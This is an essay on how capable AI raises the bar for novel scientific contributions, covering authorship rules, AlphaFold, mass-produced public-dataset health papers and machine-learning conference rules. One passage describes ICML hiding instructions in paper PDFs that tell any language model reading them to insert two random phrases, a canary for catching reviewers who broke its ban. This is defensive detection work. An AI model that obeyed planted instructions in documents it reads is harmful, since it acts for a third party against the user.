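# How routine access to capable AI changes what counts as a novel contribution in science

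## What counts as a contribution, and what it is compared with

A scientific contribution is what a piece of work adds to a field's knowledge or abilities, as judged by people who work in that field. They compare the work with what competent people in the field could readily do. A chemist who measures the boiling point of water to the nearest degree gets a correct result but contributes nothing, because any competent chemist could do the same in a few minutes. As tools improve, people can readily do more, and calculations that once filled a doctoral thesis are now undergraduate exercises. AI models have brought an unusually fast change of this kind. Routine access means that most researchers in a field can use a capable AI model at modest cost. It raises the standard for new work, so a study that would have been published in 2022 may not be publishable in 2026.

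### How reviewers judge a paper

Researchers publish in journals and, in computer science, at conferences, where editors or chairs send each submission to a few specialists for peer review. The chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues in machine learning, gave their view of its purpose when they published their 2027 submission policies. They said that review picks out the findings that deserve wide attention, since nobody can read everything. It also pushes authors to make their work stronger before others see it, and gives outsiders, such as officials, some ground for trusting technical claims they cannot check. Finally, it helps universities and funders decide who gets jobs, tenure and grants, since the real worth of a piece of research often shows only years later. They treat a publication as evidence about the researcher as well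 as about the world.

According to the chairs, reviewers judge a paper on correctness and significance. A paper is correct if it gives convincing evidence for its main claims. The chairs call this "mostly objective", though checking it can take an enormous amount of work. A finding is significant if it is new, unexpected and important, and the chairs see no objective standard for judging that. In their view, a research community is held together by its "collective taste" in problems and solutions.

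Novelty is part of significance. It depends partly on whether anybody has published the result before, but reviewers also want the result to be interesting. Probably nobody has published the product of two randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers, and a paper reporting it would be new and correct but of no interest. Priority, the credit for being first, is a separate matter. When two groups reach the same result independently, convention gives most of the recognition to the group that made it public earlier, even if only by a few weeks. This is one reason many researchers post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review.

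AI affects these criteria unevenly. Reviewers have long relied, partly without realizing it, on how a manuscript looks, because only someone with years of training could get the notation, literature review and experimental layout right. The ICLR chairs warn that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who understand none of the main claims and cannot verify them. They add that even when such papers are correct, the systems seem to have poor taste in research questions. The chairs handle thousands of submissions, but they offer no measurement of taste to support this opinion. They take the loss of appearance as a sign of expertise seriously enough that their remedy is to limit how many papers one author may submit.

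### What a name on a paper certifies

An author of a paper is expected to have done a real share of the work and to answer for it by correcting errors, replying to critics and bearing the consequences if the data turn out to be false. Most journals do not accept AI as an author because it cannot meet the second requirement. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. They are also not legal persons, so they cannot declare whether they have a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. Under COPE's statement, authors must disclose their use of AI tools and remain responsible for the parts a tool produced. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts the statement outright. The London Mathematical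 Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the same rule to the society's journals and requires authors to declare any use of AI, including in generating ideas and constructing proofs.

COPE's test for authorship concerns only answerability, so it doesn't settle how much a model contributed. A tool could do nearly all the intellectual work on a paper and still fail. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that an AI cannot be answerable for a paper but denies that authors have to be. Very large collaborations lend him some support. Nearly three thousand people signed the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, and few of them could have vouched for every part of it. A defender of COPE can reply that each of them could still answer for a share of the paper, which a model cannot do even for a paragraph it wrote.

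*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses a thought experiment to separate contribution from responsibility. A professor writes a paper with a student by email, each putting in equal effort, and then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the professor's emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow thinks the student's name should come off the paper. He also thinks it would feel strange for the professor to sign alone, and that discomfort is reasonable, since half the thinking came from a source that nobody can list as an author.

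### Baseline, floor, ceiling and uplift

The baseline for comparison is what one can expect a competent researcher with ordinary tools to produce at a given date. The date matters because AI models are among the ordinary tools of 2026 but mostly were not in 2021. The floor is the quality or quantity of output that the least skilled or least resourced researchers reach, and the ceiling is the level of the best work in the field. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve under a stated baseline.

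Suppose reviewers score papers from 0 to 10, and that without AI the weakest researchers average 3, competent ones 5 and the best 9. A new model raises the floor from 3 to 5 and competent researchers to 6, but the ceiling stays at 9. Once everybody uses the model, the baseline rises from 5 to 6, so a paper that scores 5 goes from ordinary to substandard. If a better model then takes competent researchers to 7, its uplift is two points over the baseline without AI and one point over the current baseline. Both figures are correct, so anyone who runs a trial of an AI system has to state what the participants without it were allowed to use.

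### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula captures the comparison:

contribution = value of the result − value of what others would soon have produced with ordinary tools

Suppose a scheduling specialist finds a better way to allocate operating theatres, and the hospitals that adopt it together save 1,000 hours of staff time a year. The method stays useful for ten years, so the result is worth 10,000 hours. In 2022 the work takes the specialist six months, roughly 1,000 hours. Few people have the skill, and the next group to solve the problem would have done so four years later. That group would have delivered the remaining six years of savings, or 6,000 hours, so the specialist's contribution is the other 4,000 hours.

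In 2026 an analyst uses a model to find the same method in an afternoon. Without the analyst, someone else would have found it within six months, and the hospitals would still have saved 9,500 hours over the remaining nine and a half years. The analyst's contribution is therefore 500 hours, an eighth of the specialist's. The hospitals save 10,000 hours in both cases, but society as a whole is better off in the second because finding the method now takes about four hours of work instead of 1,000.

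The method is as useful as it was, but it has become so much easier to produce that the result is now weak evidence of skill. Suppose a hiring committee has 100 applicants, ten of them outstanding. In 2022 an outstanding applicant has a 50% chance of producing a result like this one, and any other applicant has a 2% chance. On average, five outstanding applicants and 1.8 of the others will have such a paper, so a committee that sees one can put the probability that its author is outstanding at 74%. In 2026 the chances are 90% and 80%. On average, nine outstanding applicants and 72 of the others will have such a paper, so the probability falls to 11%, barely above the 10% the committee would have assumed without seeing the paper.

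How soon somebody else would have found the same result depends partly on when they would have thought of the problem. A model shortens the time needed to solve a problem more than the time until somebody poses it. If nobody else would have thought about operating theatres for another four years, the analyst's contribution is still 4,000 hours, however quickly the model answers. That value comes from having spotted the problem and, in part, from having checked the answer before hospitals relied on it. If models come to choose good questions as reliably as they answer them, spotting the problem will contribute less too.

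The formula's second term is a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper, and its first depends on reviewers' judgment of significance. The formula also conflicts with the convention of priority, which gives nearly all the credit to a team that wins a race by a week, even though the formula treats its contribution as a week of earlier access. And an independent confirmation can be valuable even though the result already exists, so the "value of the result" has to include the added confidence.

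### Protein structures before and after AlphaFold

Structural biology went through a change of this kind before chatbots were in common use. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In half a century, researchers had worked out about 130,000 distinct structures, fewer than one for every thousand proteins whose sequence they knew. In late 2020, Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the shape from the sequence, often with near-experimental accuracy. In July 2021, the company released the code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all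 those known.

From then on, the baseline for a structure paper included a good prediction that anyone could download. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, an editorial for the journals of the International Union of Crystallography, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) wrote that papers on new structures "must make new contributions to our biological understanding". They also listed what experiments can still show: how a protein changes shape with acidity, temperature or a binding partner, how many copies of it join together, and which unexpected metal ions or chemical modifications it carries. These editors are structural biologists with a stake in the matter, and they wrote partly because they had heard of reviewers who thought AlphaFold had made experiments redundant. But their list is specific enough to check, and their demand applies to their own colleagues.

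Hill and Stein counted the structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024, and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. Papers on these structures kept appearing at a similar rate in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. A backlog of old projects does not explain this, because over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. Specialists may be carrying on with what they know how to do, and they may also distrust the predictions. In a survey from a later revision of the study, quoted in the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, only 6% of structural biologists trusted predictions always or mostly enough to skip the experiment. They did use predictions as starting points. By the end of the period, more than half of the crystal structures that were solved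 from a template and had no similar protein in the archive began from an AlphaFold model. Research on proteins that had lacked a structure also grew by 16 to 25% relative to research on other proteins. This fits the theatre example, because a result that becomes easy to get stays useful and more people use it.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold2 predicts with usable confidence. Between no coverage and full coverage, deposits rose by 41% and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. The growth came mainly from structures that AlphaFold2 does not supply, which show proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules. The economists call one of the forces behind this "information substitution": a prediction lowers the value of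 an experiment that would only recover the same information, which raises the second term of the formula. In the other direction, a prediction makes it cheaper to run experiments that go beyond it.

The evidence conflicts on whether the field now explores more unknown proteins or fewer. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that a long decline in the share of novel targets stopped after AlphaFold's release, and that papers citing AlphaFold studied 38.3% more novel sequences than papers that did not. Researchers who cite AlphaFold may be the ones who already wanted hard targets, and Mohnen and Gans concede that some of the weakness in first structures began before 2021. The evidence is firmer for a shift towards experiments that add something to the prediction. None of the three studies measured credit directly, but the steady flow into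 the top journals suggests that structural biologists did not lose much credit.

The cases below are formulaic health papers, machine-learning conferences, studies of preprints and of weaker and stronger researchers, three episodes in mathematics, a proposal with a precedent in patent law, and trials that measure uplift. They are included because in each, someone, such as an editor, prize committee, patent examiner or experimenter, has to decide what to compare new work with now that the old baseline is gone.

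## Formulaic papers from public health surveys

Every two years the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) aims to recruit about 10,000 people for the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Its staff interview and examine participants, run laboratory tests, and put the results online for anyone to download. The release for 2021 to 2023 has more than 700 variables.

A typical paper takes one of these variables, such as the level of vitamin D in the blood, and reports a statistical link with one disease, such as depression. Until about 2021, journals published only a handful of these papers a year, and each counted as a small contribution. By 2025, several publishers were rejecting them in bulk, even when the data were genuine and the calculations were correct.

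### Counting the papers

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) measured the growth in these papers in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*. They searched the research indexes PubMed and Scopus for titles that contained "NHANES", a word such as "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept original studies from January 2014 to 9 October 2024 that linked a single factor to a health condition, which left 341 papers in 147 journals.

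The number of papers rose from an average of 4 a year between 2014 and 2021 to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. Authors in China accounted for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and 292 of the 316 after that.

The search looked only at titles, so part of the rise could come from a change in how researchers title their papers. The number of papers found by a plain PubMed search for NHANES grew much less, from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024. But the title search missed single-factor papers with less standard titles, and Suchak and colleagues think the true number could be in the thousands.

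They also looked at which survey years each paper covered. Fourteen papers studied the same inflammation score, which doctors can calculate from an ordinary blood count. Only four used all the available years. Two linked the score to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons for leaving years out, but an author who gives none may have tried several periods and reported one that showed a link.

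### How such a paper became cheap

Free packages for the programming languages R and Python download the survey's tables in a form ready for analysis, so the author needs no patients, no laboratory and little knowledge of how NCHS files its data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes how a group can find a topic without a hypothesis, by building a matrix of the survey's variables and searching it for statistically significant pairs.

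The analysis follows a template, usually a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of having a disease change with the factor. The author runs it several times, each time adding more background variables such as age, sex and smoking. The same script works for any pair of factor and disease once the author changes two variable names. If the result is not significant, the author can try another factor, age group or set of years. A language model can write the code and draft the text around the numbers. Richardson and Spick (2025) argue in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science* that this combination has removed most of the steps that used to slow manuscript production.

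Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, timed the writing step. They told language models to reword three kinds of published NHANES paper and changed the survey years and the numbers to match. Each manuscript took about two hours, much of it spent correcting the models' mistakes. A plagiarism detector that major publishers use found no single source that matched more than 5% of the text, the level at which overlap starts to be a problem under one publisher's guidance. The researchers did not send the manuscripts to a journal, and they doubt that careful editors would have let them through. A new analysis would also take longer than a rewrite with invented numbers, though software does most of the extra work.

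The same team searched 3,465 NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 for ones that tested the same factor against the same disease in the same national population, and found 411 of these near-duplicates. There were 3 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. Six papers in a single year linked a score for diet and lifestyle to chronic kidney disease. If five other groups are about to publish the same link, a paper reporting it adds almost nothing, even if it comes out first.

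### Why testing many pairs yields false findings

Researchers usually call a link statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If someone tests 1,000 pairs of factors and diseases and none are really connected, about 50 will still pass. Each can become a normal-looking paper whose readers have no way of knowing about the 950 failures. The list of factors and diseases that Maupin and colleagues used for their search allows more than 35,000 pairs. Testing them all would produce about 1,750 false findings if none were really connected.

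Choosing which survey years to analyze makes this worse. If a researcher tries five separate periods for each pair and reports the strongest result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to 23%, or about 226 of the 1,000 pairs. The chance would be somewhat lower if the periods overlapped.

Easy testing can also make a significant result less likely to be true. Suppose a specialist tests 20 pairs that she picked for biological reasons, and half of them are truly linked. If the survey is large enough to detect a real link 80% of the time and the significance threshold is the usual 5%, she will find, on average, 8 real links and half a false one, so about 94% of her findings are true. Someone else tests 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are truly linked. He will find about 40 real links and 48 false ones, so fewer than half of his findings are true. Both use the same data and the same test, and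 their papers may look identical.

Statisticians limit false positives by setting a stricter standard when there are more tests. Suchak and colleagues did this for depression, the disease with the most papers in their collection. They treated the 28 depression papers as one family of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. Only 13 links stayed significant, including the one with blood cadmium but not the one with vitamin D.

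That result depends on the correction method. The more common and more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have kept all 28, because the set of tests being corrected contains only published successes. But if the 28 were what remained of 200 tests, it would also keep just 13. Nobody knows how many tests the authors ran, so 13 is a reasonable estimate and not a firm count.

A correction for multiple tests also deals only with chance. A link that is real in the data can still mislead if something else causes both the factor and the disease. Maupin and colleagues cite a more careful NHANES analysis in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. They found three simple papers that reported the link anyway. Those three had 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis had 2.

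### What journals now ask for

Journals are used to dealing with fraud, but most of these papers are not fraudulent. A similar wave of papers uses FAERS, the US drug regulator's open database of suspected side effects. In Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), the pharmacologist Charles Khouri said of those papers, "It's useless papers, but they are not fake," and added, "Probably." About 100 studies searched FAERS for warning signs in 2021, and about 600 did in 2024.

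Suchak and colleagues offered editors a form letter for rejecting NHANES papers, adapted from one for another kind of formulaic study. The letter begins with the complaint that such studies "have become very easy to do", which would have made little sense as a ground for rejection when the work was slow.

Publishers have since written this into their rules. Since May 2025, Frontiers, whose journals carried 22% of the 341 papers, has required independent external validation for studies of health datasets, which means showing that the finding also holds in data from another source. One of its journals, *Frontiers in Pharmacology*, has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and had published 9 under the new guidelines by September 2025. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, where such studies made up nearly 60% of the papers in 2024, stopped considering uninvited ones in July 2025.

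PLOS, the non-profit publisher of the journal the NHANES study appeared in, announced in September 2025 that its editors would check the research question and the age of the dataset. Submissions of observational studies should also include a STROBE checklist, a standard list of what such a report should contain.

The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors for the most explicit account. Its guidelines, *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025), require them to list every paper from the past three years in which any of them reanalysed a large public dataset. They must also explain what makes the new study original, cite earlier work on the same question in the same data, say how they corrected for multiple tests, and declare what they used AI chatbots for. Authors must now write out the comparison with earlier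 work that reviewers used to make themselves. Machine-learning conferences have relied more on limiting the number of submissions.

Outside validation is the most demanding of these requirements, and it removes most chance findings. Of the 50 false findings among 1,000 unconnected pairs, only two or three would also pass in a second, independent dataset. It is less effective against hidden causes, since poor diet could distort the vitamin D result in both datasets. It may also become less demanding, because many datasets that could be used for validation are free to download too. In *How To Stop The Next 10,000 Bullshit Papers*, the research-integrity blogger jamesclaims therefore proposes requiring some new observations alongside any analysis of easily accessible public data. That would be harder to automate, but it would also shut out researchers who have no money to collect data.

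Rudan and fellow editors acknowledge that open datasets let young researchers in poorer countries do independent work at home, and they warn against treating a country of origin as a sign of misconduct. Researchers have also made useful findings with these databases. Khouri cites an analysis of side-effect reports that linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to a possible increase in bladder cancer risk. Other studies also found the risk, and the evidence led to a change in the drug's label.

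Suchak and colleagues also wanted data owners to issue access keys, so that every paper could be traced to a registered project. NCHS (2026) has kept NHANES open, citing a 2018 law that makes federal data public by default. The agency leaves oversight to analysts and journals, and has published a list of errors for reviewers to look for, such as ignoring the weights that make the sample represent the US population.

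### Later counts

The rules had not stopped the growth by the end of 2025. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 health datasets and found signs of mass-produced papers in nine, including NHANES and FAERS. The number of papers using these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than expected from the earlier trend. The number from China grew 4.2-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the rest of the world. Some of the 2025 papers must have been accepted before the rules took effect, so these figures are a poor test of whether the rules work.

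Some authors may have switched to CDC WONDER, a free US database of deaths and other health statistics. According to a GRADE Working Group (2026) summary of the same research, the word "trends" appeared in 20% of the titles of WONDER papers in 2022 and in 69% in 2025. In January 2026 Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, reported that the number of WONDER papers had grown from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. They read 40 at random and found that all used the same statistical method and had nearly identical passages on the study's limitations, despite entirely different lists of authors. They suggest that stricter rules at PLOS and Frontiers may have led paper mills, which write manuscripts and sell places on the author list, to switch to WONDER. The timing is consistent with this, but they have no direct evidence of it.

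### How much of this is due to AI

All these researchers inferred the use of AI from the timing, volume and similarity of the papers, and did not observe anyone using it. The timing fits only in part. The counts by Suchak and colleagues imply that the number of papers tripled from 11 in 2021 to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have had much effect on that year's total.

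Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, recall that in 2013 researchers were already describing an explosion of formulaic meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The motives also predate the tools. Many clinicians need publications for promotion but lack the time and data for research, and paper mills serve that demand. In the WONDER case, Maupin and colleagues suspect that junior doctors wanted publications to help them win training posts in the United States.

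Maupin and colleagues argue that the only plausible explanation for the surge in near-duplicate NHANES papers is hidden common authors who sell the same study to several clients. This goes beyond their evidence, because separate groups using the same free data and template could also produce near-duplicates. They concede that they cannot tell paper mills from honest researchers who use AI to work outside their own fields.

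The near-duplicates are still the best evidence that language models contributed to the growth, because they were rare until 2022 and then multiplied far faster than NHANES papers overall. Most likely, free data and pressure to publish started the growth and language models sped it up. The *Journal of Global Health* now collects declarations of AI use, which could provide more direct evidence, although the authors who rely on AI most have the strongest reason to understate their use.

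## How machine-learning conferences and journals changed their rules

Health journals responded to formulaic papers by asking for stronger evidence. Machine-learning conferences and journals faced a broader problem, because submissions of every kind grew much faster than the number of qualified reviewers. Most of their new rules either limit how much an author can submit or hold authors responsible for what they submit. Few of the rules mention novelty, and one journal tells its reviewers not to ask for it.

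### Growth in submissions

ICLR's submissions rose from 11,603 for its 2025 conference to 19,525 for 2026, according to its fact sheet, while the number of reviewers rose by only 18%. The conference's blog had not published an official total for 2027 by 24 November 2026. The circulating figure of 55,972 comes from a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) reposted in October. If it is right, ICLR received more papers for 2027 than for all its previous conferences combined.

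Growth at other venues makes the figure believable. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that submissions to the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) tripled in a year and its single-author submissions grew thirteenfold.

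AI does not account for all of this, since the field was already growing quickly before AI tools could do much research. But a paper now takes far less work to produce. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) describes giving a coding agent a few papers to start from and a generic outline of the research process, and getting a plausible submission after a few hours of computing. He concludes that such agents can readily produce papers good enough for a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting held alongside a conference. If so, papers of that standard are now part of the baseline for judging new contributions.

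### One workshop's papers and reviews

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a meeting on how neural networks work internally, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, even though the 2026 edition took place only seven months after the 2025 one. The program chairs, who are specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it claimed, so they decided to measure how much of the submitted text AI had written.

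Every paper and every review was run through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It estimates from the style of the prose whether a model wrote it, but cannot show who had the ideas or ran the experiments. Pangram divides a document into chunks, estimates the probability that each is AI-generated, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its chunks that are flagged.

Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% (roughly 200 papers) in 2026. The share of submissions whose first author had more than one paper at the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Both kinds of submission had higher AI scores than average.

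The spotlight papers, the small group the workshop singled out for attention, were still mostly human-written. More than 90% of them had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Detection scores rose with each lower tier and were highest among the rejected papers.

The screening process accounts for part of this pattern. The chairs desk-rejected 59 papers, so no reviewer read them. Two screens flagged the candidates, one using Pangram's score for the abstract and the other looking for invented references, and a chair read every flagged paper before deciding. Among the papers that did reach reviewers, the pattern could mean that authors who rely heavily on AI did weaker work or that reviewers marked down prose that sounds like a chatbot.

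Reviewers were using AI too. In 2024 almost every review read as human-written, but by 2026 half had at least one passage flagged as AI-written and 17% were flagged throughout. The chairs then picked out 24 heavily AI-written papers that had each received at least one clearly AI-written review and one clearly human-written review. On average, the AI-written reviews rated the same paper 1.38 points higher, and they were also more favourable on all four component ratings. Because the comparison is within each paper, the gap can't be explained by AI-using reviewers receiving better papers. However, reviewers who let AI write their reviews may be more lenient people, and 24 papers is a small sample.

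### What a detector's score can support

The workshop borrowed its scoring method from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, which used it to reject papers outright. NeurIPS also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. For 2026, the track's chairs required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing. They reasoned that AI-written text leaves the work of checking to reviewers, who cannot tell whether the author verified any of it.

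NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%, scored 100% on Pangram, an AI-text detector. A score of 100% means every window of 250 to 350 words was flagged, which can happen even if people wrote some of the sentences. The chairs therefore reran the test with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, so the result depends heavily on window size.

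They based their decisions on the stricter version and desk-rejected 178 papers:

| Pangram score | Additional ground | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 |
| 80% or more | The author had submitted several single-author papers, or an author had another desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or had not declared it | 22 |

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal. They had to supply a version history from before and after the AI edits and show that the AI had added no new substance. The 178 papers normally had no appeal.

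An obvious objection is that nobody had validated the detector on authors in 2026 who write argumentative essays and may legitimately use AI to polish them. To test permitted kinds of editing, the chairs had one model edit passages from only ten older papers. Pangram flagged none of them, but no errors in ten trials is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. In a larger test cited by Kim and colleagues, five detectors run on 50,156 peer reviews frequently labelled human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them.

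The chairs had answered part of this objection in their post. As a control, they ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 edition of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability whose papers resemble position papers and predate ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher. That puts the error rate for unedited human writing below about 2%, or at most about 18 of the 969 papers. The chairs also applied a threshold higher than 50%, either 80% or 90%, to 156 of the 178 rejected papers. Large audits found no higher rate of false accusations for non-native speakers, a common worry, according to *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. So most of the rejected papers probably contained a great deal of AI-written prose.

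The chairs concede that authors who edited heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who broke the rule. They still put the burden of proof on authors, because they think the research community should not have to spend resources on finer distinctions. This is a defensible way to protect reviewers' time, but it will lead to some unjust rejections.

Because AI-text detectors can be wrong, the ICLR chairs said that for 2026 they would act only if a senior member of the program committee found concrete evidence of a violation. They looked for references to publications that do not exist, which are easier to prove. According to the conference's retrospective (ICLR, 2026), software compared each bibliography with databases and the web, at least three people checked every flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected the confirmed cases. The software made many mistakes, for instance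 when authors had translated a foreign title into English.

### AI-written reviews

ICML 2026 provides the best evidence on what happens when reviewers use AI. Its conservative policy banned large language models (LLMs) from reviewing, while its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work or draft the review. For 29% of the papers, the authors insisted on the ban. The organizers randomly moved 1,686 of the remaining papers to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one.

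The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Kim and colleagues also randomized some reviewers and, for 940 papers, compared one review under each policy. The average gap in scores was 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer.

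Many reviewers broke the rules in a test of two policies, one banning LLM use and the other allowing some uses. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy.

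The ban therefore reduced the use of AI in reviewing by about 13 percentage points. If AI assistance raised every review score by a full point, that difference in use would have moved the average score by about 0.13, but the 95% confidence interval in the ICML study extends only to 0.07. So the generosity that the workshop chairs found is more likely to be specific to heavily AI-written papers, or to reviewers who delegate the whole review, than a general effect of AI help.

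To catch reviewers who broke its ban on LLMs, ICML hid instructions in the PDF of each paper the ban covered, rather than using AI-text detectors. The instructions told any LLM reading the paper to include two phrases drawn at random from about 170,000. If both phrases turned up in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. The organizers estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance of any false accusation among some 53,000 reviews. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and desk-rejected 497 of those reviewers' own submissions. But the method flagged only 1.5% of reviews, far below the rate of LLM use that reviewers admitted to, because it works only on someone who uploads the file and copies from the answer.

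Some venues have made AI reviews official. TMLR announced in July 2026 that every submission would receive one alongside the human reviews. The AI review assesses whether the evidence supports the claims and makes no recommendation. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, also schedules the release of an AI review to authors. TMLR has left questions of taste to people, which is sensible because models' overall scores are still inconsistent. In a University of Auckland study that Voss (2026) describes in *56.5% Score Drift*, the most consistent model gave identical scores in ten repeated evaluations for only 56.5% of ICLR papers. Ten identical scores is a strict test, and human reviewers also disagree, but the outcome for a borderline paper would still depend partly on the run.

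### Limits on how much an author may submit

ICLR's 2027 rules limit each author to 20 papers. At most one of those papers may lack an author qualified to review, meaning someone who has published at at least one of 25 listed conferences and journals. If an author is still over either limit at the deadline, the chairs reject the excess papers at random, according to the ICLR guidelines.

The chairs set the limit of 20 papers per author to prevent spam, and say that 20 is not a reasonable number for anyone to write. They could have defended a much lower limit, but it could have hurt junior researchers in large groups, who do not control which papers their professor signs. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and none had more than 20 accepted, so this limit affects very few people. The limit of one paper matters more, because about a fifth of the 2026 submissions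 came from teams with no qualified reviewer, which use up reviewers' time and supply none in return.

Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences, has guaranteed a review only to papers that have a qualified contributor, who does service for the system and vouches that the paper is ready for a leading conference. One person can do this for at most two papers. An author can submit at most 20 papers, and at most five as first author.

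*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a rule for "thinly sliced contributions", where people split one idea into many papers. All of an author's submissions to the conference count as prior work for one another, so each paper has to cite and discuss the related ones. A fifth paper on the same idea must therefore add something to the other four, even though they haven't been published yet. If the abuse is serious, ICML can reject every paper by any of the authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about it.

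TMLR has the most carefully designed limit on submissions per author. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the journal's editors-in-chief, created it. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) objects to fixed limits because a paper with nine co-authors counts as much against each of them as a solo paper counts against its author. Counting only an equal share of the paper against each author would be too lenient, since people could add names in order to submit more.

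His solution is a yearly budget in which the cost per author falls as the author list grows, but more slowly than equal division would imply. TMLR chose two numbers to set the scale. Someone who writes only alone may submit two papers a year, and someone who writes only in teams of nine may submit nine. A solo paper therefore uses 1/2 of its author's yearly budget and a nine-author paper uses 1/9 of each author's. The formula fills in the values between them:

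| Authors on each paper | Share of each author's budget | Papers allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 22% | 4 |
| 5 | 16% | 6 |
| 9 | 11% | 9 |

A paper can be submitted only if every co-author has enough submission budget left. An author with one solo paper and four nine-author papers has used 1/2 + 4/9 of the budget, or about 94%, and cannot join a fifth nine-author paper. Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget.

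TMLR's limits leave some room for padding author lists. In the credit model Shah uses, the lead author of a nine-author paper receives about 35% of the recognition. The nine papers TMLR allows such a team would therefore bring the lead author 3.2 papers' worth of credit, compared with 2 for someone who writes alone. A strict version of Shah's rule would remove this advantage by allowing the team only five papers, while equal division would allow 18 papers, worth 6.4 to the lead author. TMLR's rule falls between the two. It favours real collaborations but gives up some protection against fake ones.

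### Making authors answer for their papers

ICLR publishes all authors' names after it makes its decisions, even for rejected and withdrawn papers. The practice predates the present wave of submissions, but the ICLR chairs think it has become more useful, because people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names to the work in public. Limited evidence from the workshop suggests that authors do care. When its chairs asked permission to print the most AI-sounding abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused.

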